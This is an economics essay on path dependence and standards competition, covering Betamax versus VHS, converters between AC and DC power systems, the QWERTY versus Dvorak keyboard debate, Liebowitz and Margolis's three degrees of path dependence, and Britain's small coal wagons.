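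Sony began selling the Betamax in Japan in 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC), a much smaller manufacturer, brought out VHS in October 1976. Both machines descended from a bulkier recorder that Sony had developed for schools and other institutions. They cost and performed about the same, but neither could play the other's cassettes. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) gives the production figures.

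| Year | Beta machines made (thousands) | VHS machines made (thousands) | Beta share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 0.3% |

VHS took the lead in 1978, too early for rentals to be the cause. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners bought no pre-recorded tapes, and as late as 1983 only 8 per cent called them important. Tape sales and rentals doubled every year between 1982 and 1986. By the end of 1978 VHS and Betamax makers had together produced about 2.5 million machines, roughly 1 per cent of what they would produce by 1988, and VHS was only 114,000 ahead.

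Cusumano and colleagues attribute the early lead mostly to alliances. In late 1974 Sony offered the Betamax to JVC, to JVC's parent company Matsushita, and to the American firm RCA, but it had already started tooling up its factory, which left a partner little to decide. Sony turned Hitachi away in 1975, and its chairman, Akio Morita, ruled out making recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC, by contrast, licensed VHS widely, supplied finished machines to companies that could not yet build them, and let its partners help refine the design. Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi had joined by the end of 1976, and Matsushita publicly adopted VHS in January 1977. JVC behaved much as Katz and Shapiro would expect of a firm with a small network.

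Matsushita also gave the VHS group more production capacity. In 1978 it could make 100,000 recorders a month, out of 126,000 for the group as a whole. The Beta group could make 65,000.

Playing time also mattered. A Betamax cassette initially ran for one hour. RCA had tested its own recorders on 200 customers and concluded that nothing under two hours would sell, so it turned Sony down. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and had a four-hour version working within two months. RCA agreed to take about 50,000 that year. General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands then joined the VHS side, reasoning that the format RCA supported would probably dominate. This is very close to the first row of the Katz and Shapiro table, with distributors in place of consumers.

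Replying to Arthur in 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis argued that playing time decided the contest and that VHS won because it gave people what they wanted. The dates support this fairly well. Sony reached two hours in March 1977, but VHS had four by that October, and Beta's share fell by 16 percentage points in 1978. In March 1979 Sony took a slight lead with four and a half hours, which it kept until Matsushita introduced six hours in August. Beta's share fell by only one point that year, though one year's figures are weak evidence and other things were changing too. Liebowitz added in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette was a lasting advantage because it let the tape run faster for any given playing time, which gave a better picture.

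They also presented substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better machine for consumers. Cusumano and colleagues think its picture may have been slightly better, but they found that neither format ever had more than a brief advantage in picture quality, features or price. Sony introduced most of the new features first during the years when it was losing market share.

Liebowitz and Margolis left little support for the popular story that a worse recorder won by luck. They did not show that increasing returns were absent, because in 1995 they answered only Arthur's short account and left out the evidence that distributors were following one another. RCA chose VHS for its longer playing time, and RCA's decision persuaded several other companies, so both a real advantage for consumers and a bandwagon contributed to the outcome.

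Cusumano and colleagues confirm that Arthur's rental mechanism existed but place it late in the contest. They believe VHS would probably have won without it, though Beta might have survived as a second format. One of them, Richard Rosenbloom, told Puffert privately that companies had expected a single winner largely because they foresaw a market in pre-recorded films. If so, the expectation of rentals mattered from the start. But their article reports that one leading American firm concluded as late as 1982 that consumers would not accept tape rentals, so not every company foresaw this market.

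The race may also not have been over in 1978. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated alternative histories of the American market and found no irreversible critical mass, a number of users beyond which success was guaranteed. Sony's countermoves interrupted the rise of VHS only temporarily, and in 1988 Sony started making VHS recorders itself. JVC won but, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern, earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly.

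### Agreeing before the launch

A race is only one route to a common standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) compare it with following a leader, negotiating in a standards body and using converters, each of which has its own drawbacks.

In the mid-1990s, Sony and Philips had one design for a high-capacity disc, and Toshiba and its partners had another. The two groups negotiated and settled on a single format, the DVD, in 1995, a year before the first players went on sale. Puffert cites the DVD and the earlier compact disc as cases in which suppliers foresaw that one system would take the market and agreed on it from the outset. Their agreement removed any chance of a path-dependent race, so nobody who bought an early player was left with a losing format.

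Early agreement on a standard keeps people from backing a loser, but it also fixes the design when the parties know least about what buyers will want. Sony had run into this problem before the Betamax. In 1970 it seemed ready to launch a fairly small video recorder, but Matsushita and JVC could not yet mass-produce anything like it. The three companies compromised on a standard with wide tape and a large cassette. Schools bought the resulting machine, but it was too big and expensive for most homes. Sony's managers decided that the compromise had been a mistake, which made them unwilling to compromise again over the Betamax.

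### Converters

A *converter* lets incompatible systems work together, so people can switch without losing their connection to those who don't. In the example of the 100 users, a converter that preserves half the benefit of being connected to someone on the other standard lowers the critical mass from 41 to 31. If it preserves 80 per cent, a person who switches alone gets 21 + 0.8 × 99 = 100.2, slightly more than the 100 they had before. Users then no longer need to move together, so they are no longer locked in.

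The same converter can also keep an old system in use. Suppose 60 of the 100 have moved and the other 40 would each have to pay 30 to convert.

| | Without a converter | With an 80 per cent converter |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 40 stays | 40 | 88 |
| One of the 40 moves alone | 81 − 30 = 51 | 112.2 − 30 = 82.2 |
| All 40 move | 120 − 30 = 90 | 120 − 30 = 90 |

Without the converter, each of the 40 gains by moving, and all 40 end up with a benefit of 90. With the converter, each does better by staying, so their benefit remains at 88. The 60 who moved earlier would also prefer the others to join them, since that would raise their own benefit from 112 to 120. The loss is small, and converters spare people much disruption, but the old system lasts longer than its users would choose if they could decide together.

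Markets also don't reliably supply converters at the right time. A theoretical paper, *The Provision of (Two Way) Converters in the Transition Process*, finds that converters may come too late, because whoever pays for one ignores the benefit to users of the rival technology. The wrong group may also provide them. A company with a dominant network may resist converters for the reason Katz and Shapiro identified.

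In electricity supply, a converter had both effects at once. Thomas Edison's first power stations, from 1882, produced direct current at 110 volts, which they could not send economically for more than about a mile. Alternating current can be sent much further because transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for use. By the 1890s many engineers expected alternating current to replace direct current soon, but city customers already had direct-current motors and wiring.

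The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns alternating current into direct current, connected the two kinds of electrical system. In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, a French republication of their 1988 article, David and Bunn (1991) examine how it influenced the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. With converters, a utility could build one large alternating-current station outside the city and turn its old stations into substations, without its customers having to replace anything.

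That arrangement helped alternating current take over generation while direct current remained in use in the streets. Millard (1992), in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems and the Persistence of Direct Current*, finds that mixed systems dominated supply in the early twentieth century. Even at Niagara Falls, where the power station opened in 1895 as a showpiece for alternating current, the largest customers converted the power to direct current for trams and city use.

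The converter made this possible, but direct current also had its own merits. Its motors were better at starting heavy loads and running at variable speeds, which suited trams and lifts. ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, an article on an engineering history wiki, adds that substations could keep batteries in reserve in case of failures. In 1896 even Charles Steinmetz, the leading theorist of alternating current, recommended direct current wherever there were enough customers to pay for a substation. So keeping the old system was probably the right decision for some years.

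Alternating-current motors improved, and by about 1920 most utilities found the substations too expensive and had begun converting their customers. Cities with small direct-current districts finished quickly. The New York Edison Company did not begin until 1928, and the last direct-current customer in Manhattan kept its supply until 2007.

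## Is QWERTY an inferior keyboard kept in place by history?

David based his 1985 article on the difficulty of moving trained typists from one keyboard to another, for which there was no equivalent of the rotary converter that could join two kinds of electricity supply. Economists have argued about the typewriter ever since, often without separating three questions: whether the original layout was arbitrary, whether it is worse than the alternatives today, and whether anybody would gain by switching. One can answer "no", "slightly" and "mostly not" to these and still accept much of David's history.

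Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. He applied for a patent in 1867. His machine's typebars, metal strips with a letter at the end, hung in a circle beneath the paper and swung up to strike it from below. Two bars struck in quick succession tended to jam. The typist could not see the printing point and discovered the jam only later, from a string of repeated letters. Over six years of work on the machine, Sholes and his backer James Densmore changed its alphabetical keyboard into something close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last few changes, such as moving R to the top row.

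The typewriter cost $125 and sold badly. At the beginning of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were introducing designs that could not jam in the same way, some of which had no typebars. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose middle row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

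Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers had little reason to train typists, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. Typists and offices therefore followed each other's choice of layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars gave in and offered QWERTY as an option.

David argued that the timing was decisive. The new mechanisms that freed the keyboard from its typebars made layouts cheap to change, just as touch typing was making typists expensive to retrain. A company selling the Ideal keyboard could sell to every office with QWERTY typists by switching to QWERTY, and would have had the same reason to switch whichever keyboard was better. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system".

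Paul David had thin evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard: a wartime US Navy test, speed records, and an Apple advertisement. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged his claim in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative.

### A layout for a machine that disappeared

Sholes's letters suggest that, contrary to a popular story, he did not arrange the keys to slow typists down. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) examined about 600 documents from the Densmore family's papers and found that the inventors worried a great deal about speed, though mostly as a mechanical matter. In 1879 Sholes thought nobody could type more than 30 words a minute on the machine if they had to push each key all the way down.

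The economist Neil Kay had already tested two other stories with some probability theory and a text search. One, which David repeats, is that Remington put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that salesmen could peck out the name quickly. The name uses seven different letters, and the row holds ten of the 26. If somebody had scattered the letters at random, the chance of all seven landing there would have been

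10/26 × 9/25 × 8/24 × 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.00018,

or roughly 1 in 5,000. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, took this as support for the story. But it rules out only a random scatter, and Sholes had other reasons for moving letters such as E and I to the top. Galbraith and Kay now consider the salesman story unlikely.

The other story is that Sholes used a list of the most common letter pairs to keep the typebars for those letters apart. Such a list would have been nearly useless. If 44 typebars are arranged randomly in a circle, any two have a 2 in 43 chance of being neighbours, so the probability of separating all of a dozen common pairs is about (1 − 2/43)¹² ≈ 0.56. The alphabetical keyboard that Sholes started from already kept apart every pair on the three modern lists Kay checked.

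Kay thinks Sholes worked the other way round. There were only 18 numbers and punctuation marks to separate the letters, so some letters had to sit side by side. The linkage connected the top two rows of keys to one half of the circle, alternating between the rows, so nearly every letter in the QWERTY row had a number on either side. Most of the letters that had to sit side by side were therefore in the other half. Almost all of them were consonants that rarely appear together in English, such as X and D, or V and G.

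To test the idea, Kay counted how often typing out books of the period would have used neighbouring type bars in succession. He started with Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which is about 145,000 words long. In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, he added the figure for the Dvorak keyboard, the best-known modern rival. He repeated the count with Dickens and a later Remington in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*.

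| Layout | Neighbouring pairs in *Life on the Mississippi* (1873 typebars) | Neighbouring pairs in *A Tale of Two Cities* (1896 typebars) |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

A typist copying Twain would have met a risky pair about once in every 1,000 words on QWERTY, compared with once in every 26 words on the alphabetical keyboard. Half of the risky pairs on QWERTY were in proper names or in "neighbor", "enjoy" and related words.

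*RKooperberg Video Documentary* (Kooperberg, 2015), a student project, cites a 1949 analysis that seems to conflict with Kay's count. It found that QWERTY used "close" typebars for 26 per cent of pairs, against 22 per cent for a random layout. The two results may be compatible, because Kay counted only adjacent bars. E and R had one bar between them, so his count left out ER and RE, which appear 17,275 times in Twain's book. If bars two places apart had also jammed, QWERTY would have been a poor design. Kay tested this repeatedly on an 1896 Remington and found that one bar in between was enough to prevent jamming, so his explanation still holds, though it depends on how that machine behaved.

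He calls the layout "near-optimal", which goes a little beyond his evidence. He compared it with an alphabetical keyboard, Dvorak and various rearrangements, and Galbraith and Kay later looked at ten more swaps, but nobody in this exchange searched all possible arrangements.

*Research Policy* published Kay's main article in 2013 with replies from Arthur, Margolis and Jean-Philippe Vergne. Margolis praised Kay's work and suggested trying the method on French and German texts, which Kay did. On the 1896 machine, the bar for Z sat between those for A and S, which is safe in English. Z is common in German, and the German keyboard puts the rarer Y there instead, while the Italian and French ones use W. Kay found that each national version suited its own language at least as well as any of the others would have. These changes are better evidence of intention than the English counts, because each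 is small and seems to prevent a particular clash. Arthur remarked that the QWERTY debate had become a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Vergne titled his reply *QWERTY is dead; long live path dependence*, implying that the theory could survive the loss of its favourite example.

Kay has drawn opposite conclusions from the same finding. In 2011 he thought it strongly supported David and Arthur, because a serious but temporary problem had shaped a lasting standard. By 2013 he thought it counted against them, because a deliberate and skilful design is hard to describe as an accident. The earlier reading seems closer to what David argued. David had said that Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce clashes, and even a careful first choice fits his theory if it outlasted the reasons for it. From the mid-1890s, typewriters that struck the front of the paper began to replace the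 old design. Galbraith and Kay note that the new machines could still jam, but the rule about neighbouring bars no longer mattered much. So the first choice was not arbitrary, but the reason for it had lapsed by about 1915, when Remington gave up the old machines.

### Why nobody patented it

Galbraith and Kay also ask why Sholes never patented the layout. His 1878 patent has a drawing of a QWERTY keyboard, but all its claims concern the mechanism. Inventors could patent keyboards, as August Dvorak later did with thirteen claims explaining the logic of his design. Galbraith and Kay suggest that Sholes and Densmore were guarding a trade secret. To patent the layout, they would have had to publish the rule behind it, which competitors could then have used to devise other layouts. Printing the layout in a drawing at least stopped anyone else from patenting it.

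This fits the facts, but the direct evidence for it is mostly that the letters contain only a few minor remarks about keyboard design, which Galbraith and Kay take as a sign of secrecy. The partners would have written about as little if they had thought the layout unimportant. They were still discussing extra keys and rows in 1877. Densmore's letter of November 1872 probably marks the arrival of QWERTY. In it he said that the change had forced him to "unlearn as well as learn" and that it was better to have all the keyboards alike, but he gave no reason for the new arrangement.

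Whatever Sholes intended, the lack of a patent on QWERTY meant that no one could charge for it or keep it from competitors. Rival manufacturers who wanted trained typists for their customers could therefore copy it.

### Typing schools and typing contests

Jamming cannot explain why the makers of the Hammond and the Blickensderfer added QWERTY, because those machines had no typebars. David's explanation is that typists had already learned the layout. Liebowitz and Margolis spent most of their effort on a different explanation, common in popular histories, that a single typing contest established QWERTY as the standard. In that contest, held in Cincinnati on 25 July 1888, Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, used a Remington to beat Louis Taub, who hunted for the keys of a Caligraph, which had another layout.

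*Typing Errors* (1996), the version of their article published in *Reason*, reports a search of the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889. Typing contests were common, and Remington did not win them all. A week after the Cincinnati contest, McGurrin won in New York at 95.8 words a minute, but May Orr reached 95.2 and M. Grant 93.8, so he was not the only fast typist. In early 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. The Caligraph also struck the paper from below, which suggests that an expert could type fast on that kind of machine without QWERTY.

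Liebowitz and Margolis infer that other keyboards had a fair chance against QWERTY and lost. Most offices buying typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so a manufacturer with a better layout could have trained typists and supplied them with its machines. Manufacturers were still running placement services for typists in 1923.

Puffert accepts the evidence about the contests but thinks it does not answer David's argument. In David's account, the Cincinnati contest simply showed that touch typing worked, at a time when independent schools and manuals were teaching it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis did not address those schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists, but did not show that any did while QWERTY was taking over. The placement service they cite dates from 1923, thirty years too late. Puffert thinks the answer depends on how much of the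 early teaching came from manufacturers rather than outsiders, which neither side had settled. He adds that David's evidence that typists drove the manufacturers' decisions now looks less than conclusive.

On balance, David's mechanism is still the best account of the 1890s. It explains why companies that had no jamming problem and had their own keyboard layouts adopted QWERTY. The alternative is that QWERTY was better to type on, but there is little evidence of that apart from its success.

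### How much faster is Dvorak?

August Dvorak, a professor of education at the University of Washington, patented his keyboard with a colleague in 1936. He put the vowels, about 40 per cent of all typing, under the left hand and the consonants that usually go with them under the right, so that the hands take turns. An article by the keyboard's supporters, which Shipman keeps online, explains that this lets one finger move into position while another is striking. Time reported that children at the University of Chicago's demonstration school learned to type twice as fast on it, but that only 1,000 Dvorak machines had sold by then.

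Liebowitz and Margolis object that Dvorak compared pupils at that selective school with pupils at ordinary high schools, even though the two groups differed in age, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even then, the gap between them seemed to shrink as training went on.

The larger claims for Dvorak come from a 1944 Navy test. They include one, repeated by David, that retraining would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis had trouble finding the report and eventually got a copy from a Dvorak organisation. In the test, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists were given extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent from 29 words a minute.

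The comparison was unfair. The Navy measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four, because three of the QWERTY typists had begun with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated from the report's footnotes that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. The report also doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group. The Dvorak typists had unusually good dexterity but typed far below the Navy's own standard, so they might have improved quickly on any keyboard.

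August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and according to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, he ran the experiment himself. Galbraith and Kay add that the Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters because of the report, but that the Treasury blocked the purchase.

In 1956 Strong tested Dvorak retraining for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. Strong then matched them with ten QWERTY typists and gave both groups further training, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

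| Trial | Typists | Training on Dvorak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 on Dvorak, 18 on QWERTY | 83 hours | Speed up 75% on Dvorak and 28% on QWERTY, by different measures |
| Strong, 1956 | 10 on Dvorak, 10 on QWERTY | Well over 100 hours | Old speed regained, then slower progress than on QWERTY |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 on Dvorak, no QWERTY group | 104 hours | 2.6% faster than before |
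| Oregon State University, 1978 | No QWERTY group | 100 hours | Up to 97.6% of old speed |

Dvorak's opponents distrust him, and his supporters distrust Strong just as much. One supporter, Randy Cassingham, quoted in the forum thread *Was the QWERTY keyboard purposely designed to slow typists?*, says that Strong destroyed his raw data and had already shown his bias in writing in 1949. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, supporters also blame Liebowitz and Margolis for keeping quiet about such facts while stressing Dvorak's own interest.

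If the charge is true, it most weakens the second half of Strong's test, in which QWERTY training beat Dvorak training. That result comes from 20 people, and nobody can recheck it. His figure for retraining time is much more reliable, because the two trials from the 1970s, in which he had no part, also found that typists needed about 100 hours to get back to roughly their original speed.

None of these trials shows how fast someone who learned on Dvorak would type after years of practice. Researchers have mostly estimated that by calculation. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) used a computer to simulate a skilled typist's hands typing the same text on several layouts. Dvorak was 5.4 per cent faster than QWERTY, and the alphabetical layouts were 2 to 9 per cent slower. They also quote an earlier calculation of 2.6 per cent for Dvorak and another of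 up to 11 per cent. The three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent. Norman later told Puffert that, judging by several more recent studies, QWERTY was about 10 per cent less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives.

The simulation also shows why the gap is modest. Excluding the space bar, 67 per cent of typing on Dvorak is on the middle row, where the fingers rest, compared with only about a third on QWERTY. QWERTY also overworks the left hand. But typists are faster when they type successive letters with different hands, and QWERTY alternates hands fairly well. Norman and Fisher attribute this to Sholes's wish to keep successive letters apart, so his solution to a mechanical problem may have helped typists by luck. Galbraith and Kay rate QWERTY above Dvorak on this measure, but they looked at only the ten most common pairs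 and five most common triplets of letters, and hand alternation is one factor among several.

QWERTY is therefore probably 2 to 10 per cent slower for an expert. This is far below the 20 to 40 per cent in the Apple advertisement that David quoted, but more than "about as good as any alternative" suggests, at least for people who type all day. Other changes to the keyboard have mattered more. A researcher whom Norman and Fisher cite estimated that not having to press return at the end of each line would save at least 7 per cent, and word processors have since made this possible without requiring anyone to learn a new letter layout.

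### Who would gain by switching

Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if the Navy's figures had been right, an employer would have recovered the cost of retraining at least 23 times over in the first year. It is hard to believe that every large typing pool in America turned down such an investment. Kay replies that in a competitive market even 2.3 per cent ought to be enough for the better product to win, unless something holds it back. Both arguments are strong, and they differ largely over switching costs.

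A rough calculation shows how much the time needed to recoup retraining depends on the person. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and the full gain in speed, *g*, arrives straight afterwards. Typing that used to take an hour then takes 1/(1 + *g*) hours, so the typist recovers the 100 hours after doing work that would have taken 100(1 + *g*)/*g* hours at the old speed.

| Gain in speed | Work needed to recover 100 hours | Typing 4 hours a day, 240 days a year | Typing half an hour a day, 240 days a year |
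|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 4,450 hours | 4.6 years | 37 years |
| 5% | 2,100 hours | 2.2 years | 17.5 years |
| 10% | 1,100 hours | 1.1 years | 9 years |

These figures overstate the case for switching to Dvorak. In the trials, 100 hours of retraining only brought people back to about their old speed, and the same hours spent on QWERTY would have made them faster. An employer also had to expect that some typists would leave before the investment paid off. Still, if Norman's 10 per cent is right, switching might well have been worthwhile for a professional who typed all day for decades, provided the next job had a Dvorak machine. For almost everyone else, it is not worthwhile. Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis's claim that switching would cost more than it gained "appears to stand", and adds that David had never explicitly claimed otherwise. Liebowitz and Margolis's later classification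 of path dependence by degrees depends on the same comparison of costs and gains.

Equipment was the smaller part of the cost of switching. In the 1930s a workshop could convert a typewriter for $5, and on a computer the user can change the layout in the settings. In 1985, David already doubted that many people would use the Apple IIc's switch to Dvorak. Hardly anyone changes layout now that it is free, which Galbraith and Kay take as evidence that history isn't what keeps QWERTY in use. They also cite a 2018 study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group were slow, careful typists, for whom typing a few per cent faster would matter very little.

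Beginners are the harder case for that view because they have nothing to unlearn. If their choice were really open, even a small advantage should attract them to another layout. But they learn on whatever keyboard is in front of them, with QWERTY printed on the keys, and they will need QWERTY again on other people's machines. Some of the old network effect therefore remains, though it now keeps in place a layout that disadvantages most of its users very little.

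## When does a poor outcome count as a mistake that could be corrected?

People may sensibly keep a keyboard that is a few per cent slower than an alternative, because most of them would lose more by relearning than they would gain. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They divided path dependence into three degrees, according to what people lose by taking one path instead of another and whether anyone could have prevented the loss.

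In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Somebody who parts their hair on the left on a whim may keep doing so for life, but would have been no better off parting it on the right. In the second degree, people choose sensibly given what they know, and learn later that another choice would have served them better. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with an imaginary history of the video recorder. If Betamax had proved much better only after VHS had won, buyers would have had reason to regret their choice, but it would not have been an error. In the third degree, people could have avoided the loss or could still correct it. Suppose most early buyers had preferred Betamax but did not know that the others did too, so a small lead for VHS grew until it took the market. Better information at the time would have prevented the mistake.

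Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third degree a serious challenge to standard economics. They call such a loss *remediable*, a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. To show that a loss is remediable, a critic has to name a feasible remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the costs of administering it and getting people to switch together.

Suppose users each get 10 from an old system and would each get 13, after paying for conversion, if they all moved to a new one. If organising the move costs 2 each, less than the gain of 3, staying put is a remediable inefficiency. If it costs 4 each, they are right to stay, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call the outcome inefficient. The test becomes circular if the only evidence that organising a move cost too much is that people stayed with a poor technology, so somebody has to estimate those costs separately.

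### Paying people to go first

Liebowitz and Margolis expect remediable losses to be rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by correcting it. They tried this argument on Arthur's second payoff table, in which technology A starts with a payoff of 10 and improves slowly, while B starts at 4 and improves fast.

The calculation treats the payoffs as rising in steps, so that the first ten adopters of B get 4 each, the next ten get 7, and so on. To match an untried A, an owner of B must give the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each. B is as good as an untried A for the third ten adopters and better from the thirty-first on, when the owner can charge for the difference.

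| Adopters of B | Payoff from B | Most the owner can charge | Owner's running balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 | −6 | −60 |
| 11–20 | 7 | −3 | −90 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| 31–40 | 13 | 3 | −60 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 51–60 | 19 | 9 | 90 |
| 91–100 | 31 | 21 | 750 |

The owner breaks even at the fiftieth adopter and is 750 ahead by the hundredth. If each adoption brings a small improvement, rather than every tenth bringing a large one, the launch costs 63 instead of 90, but the pattern is the same.

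Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of two cities competing for firms that benefit from being near one another. A landowner in city B can offer early arrivals low rents or subsidies, because later arrivals will pay more for the sites. If 100 firms are expected, locating at A creates a total value of 1,450 and locating at B creates 1,750, so B's landowner can outbid A's. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, apparently an addition error.) They accept that a city may have many landowners who struggle to coordinate, but point out that B's owners could capture a smaller share of the gain than A's owners and still attract the firms.

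For this to work, somebody has to own B. The owner must also foresee that B will improve and that enough people will adopt it. If only 40 people do, the owner loses 60. Finance is probably the easiest condition to meet. An owner who gains ten adopters a year and borrows at 20 per cent clears the debt in the seventh year, compared with the fifth if the loan is interest-free. The ability to charge later adopters is less secure. If rivals can copy B freely after the fortieth adoption, the owner recovers only 30 of the 90 and would do better not to begin.

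Timing matters too, because the arithmetic applies to a case where A is still untried. August Dvorak owned a patent on his keyboard, but by 1936 the keyboard had to compete with one that nearly every typist already knew.

Liebowitz and Margolis cite the video recorder as a case in which sponsors changed the path, since the backers of VHS invested heavily and overtook Betamax, which had an early lead. The example is fair, but Katz and Shapiro showed that sponsorship can also help an inferior technology beat a better one that has no owner.

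An owner might be unnecessary if each adopter's benefit depended on how many people eventually joined. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if 100 buyers all knew the payoffs in the table, they would all choose B and get 31 each. That outcome is an equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing A, because a buyer who expects all the others to choose A would get 19 from A and only 4 as the sole adopter of B. Buyers who know all the payoffs still can't tell which equilibrium to expect, so somebody has to coordinate them.

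### Losses nobody could foresee

David thought third-degree path dependence was incoherent, since sensible people would not stay for long in a situation they all knew they would gain by leaving. This objection works against a loss that people could correct today, but less well against one they could have avoided in the past, which Liebowitz and Margolis also count. In their hypothetical example, buyers who misjudge one another's tastes could buy VHS machines and learn what the others prefer only after switching had become too expensive. They would then be in a stable position that they could have avoided.

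David's point about the cost of switching is stronger. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 13, people who had started on the new system would have had 14 each, since they would have had nothing to convert. If the move costs 2 each to organise, they move and end up with 11, having lost 3. If it costs 4, they stay at 10, having lost 4. The losses are similar, yet Liebowitz and Margolis would call the old system inefficient only when the move costs 2. David argues that economists advising governments should consider whether people could have avoided such costs at the outset, as well as whether they are worth incurring now.

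Kenneth Arrow had already noted, in his foreword to Arthur's book, that the model applies where "expectations are based on limited information". Puffert makes this the centre of his reply. Buyers and suppliers may all believe that A will go on being better, and then nobody with money sees any reason to subsidise B. He thinks most of the cases David and Arthur cared about are like this, and that the two sides have often argued about different questions, because the sceptics were looking for market failure and the others mostly were not. Liebowitz and Margolis can accept all of this, but they would put these cases in the second degree and say that a loss nobody could have known about is not an inefficiency "in any meaningful sense".

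However, ignorance can sometimes be remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which people choose between technologies of unknown merit and learn about each one only by using it. Private buyers ignore the value of that knowledge to others, so they try too few alternatives. A planner who counted that value would experiment more and might avoid settling on the inferior technology. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a third-degree case, because a remedy exists in principle. Whether a loss was unforeseeable may therefore depend on whether anyone could have paid for the experiments needed to foresee it.

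Liebowitz and Margolis are less patient with claims about knowledge that nobody ever acquired. Some people argue, for example, that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. Liebowitz and Margolis call this *hypothetical path dependence*, and object that it can have no real examples and that nobody could disprove it.

### Britain's coal wagons

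The small wagons that carried coal on Britain's railways are the hardest case for the sceptics, because here a historian has estimated what people lost. In 1915 Thorstein Veblen called them "silly little bobtailed carriages", but he did not think the railways were stupid to keep them, because the terminals, tracks and shunting yards of the world's oldest railway system had grown up with the wagons, and nobody could easily change one part without changing the rest.

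Many of the wagons belonged to collieries and other users, and the railways only hauled them. According to Puffert, this arrangement suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, and the government gave wagon owners legal rights to protect them from possible exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century these rights were a heavy burden on the railways, which had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners a lot of compensation.

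Steamindex's *Background factors*, a page on a railway history site, reproduces E. A. Gibbins's account of the wagons' condition. The standard wagon held 10 tons from about 1912 and 12 tons after the First World War. In 1944 a study by the railway companies found that 76 per cent of private wagons still had grease-lubricated axle boxes, which overheated ten times as often as oil-lubricated ones. Two trains of these wagons took up as much space in the timetable as three trains of better wagons. Gibbins's book is self-published and argues hard for the railways' side, but he takes most of these details from official files and company records. He also mentions that the North Eastern Railway, one of the few railways to supply its own coal wagons, built 20-ton wagons from early in the century. This suggests that ownership mattered, although those wagons carried coal for shipment and not small loads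 for local merchants.

Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, defended the small wagon on those grounds. A small load could travel by rail to a point near the customer, which saved on expensive road delivery. Small wagons may have raised the railways' costs, but they lowered the cost of delivery from the station, so they were "neither a bad choice nor an oddity".

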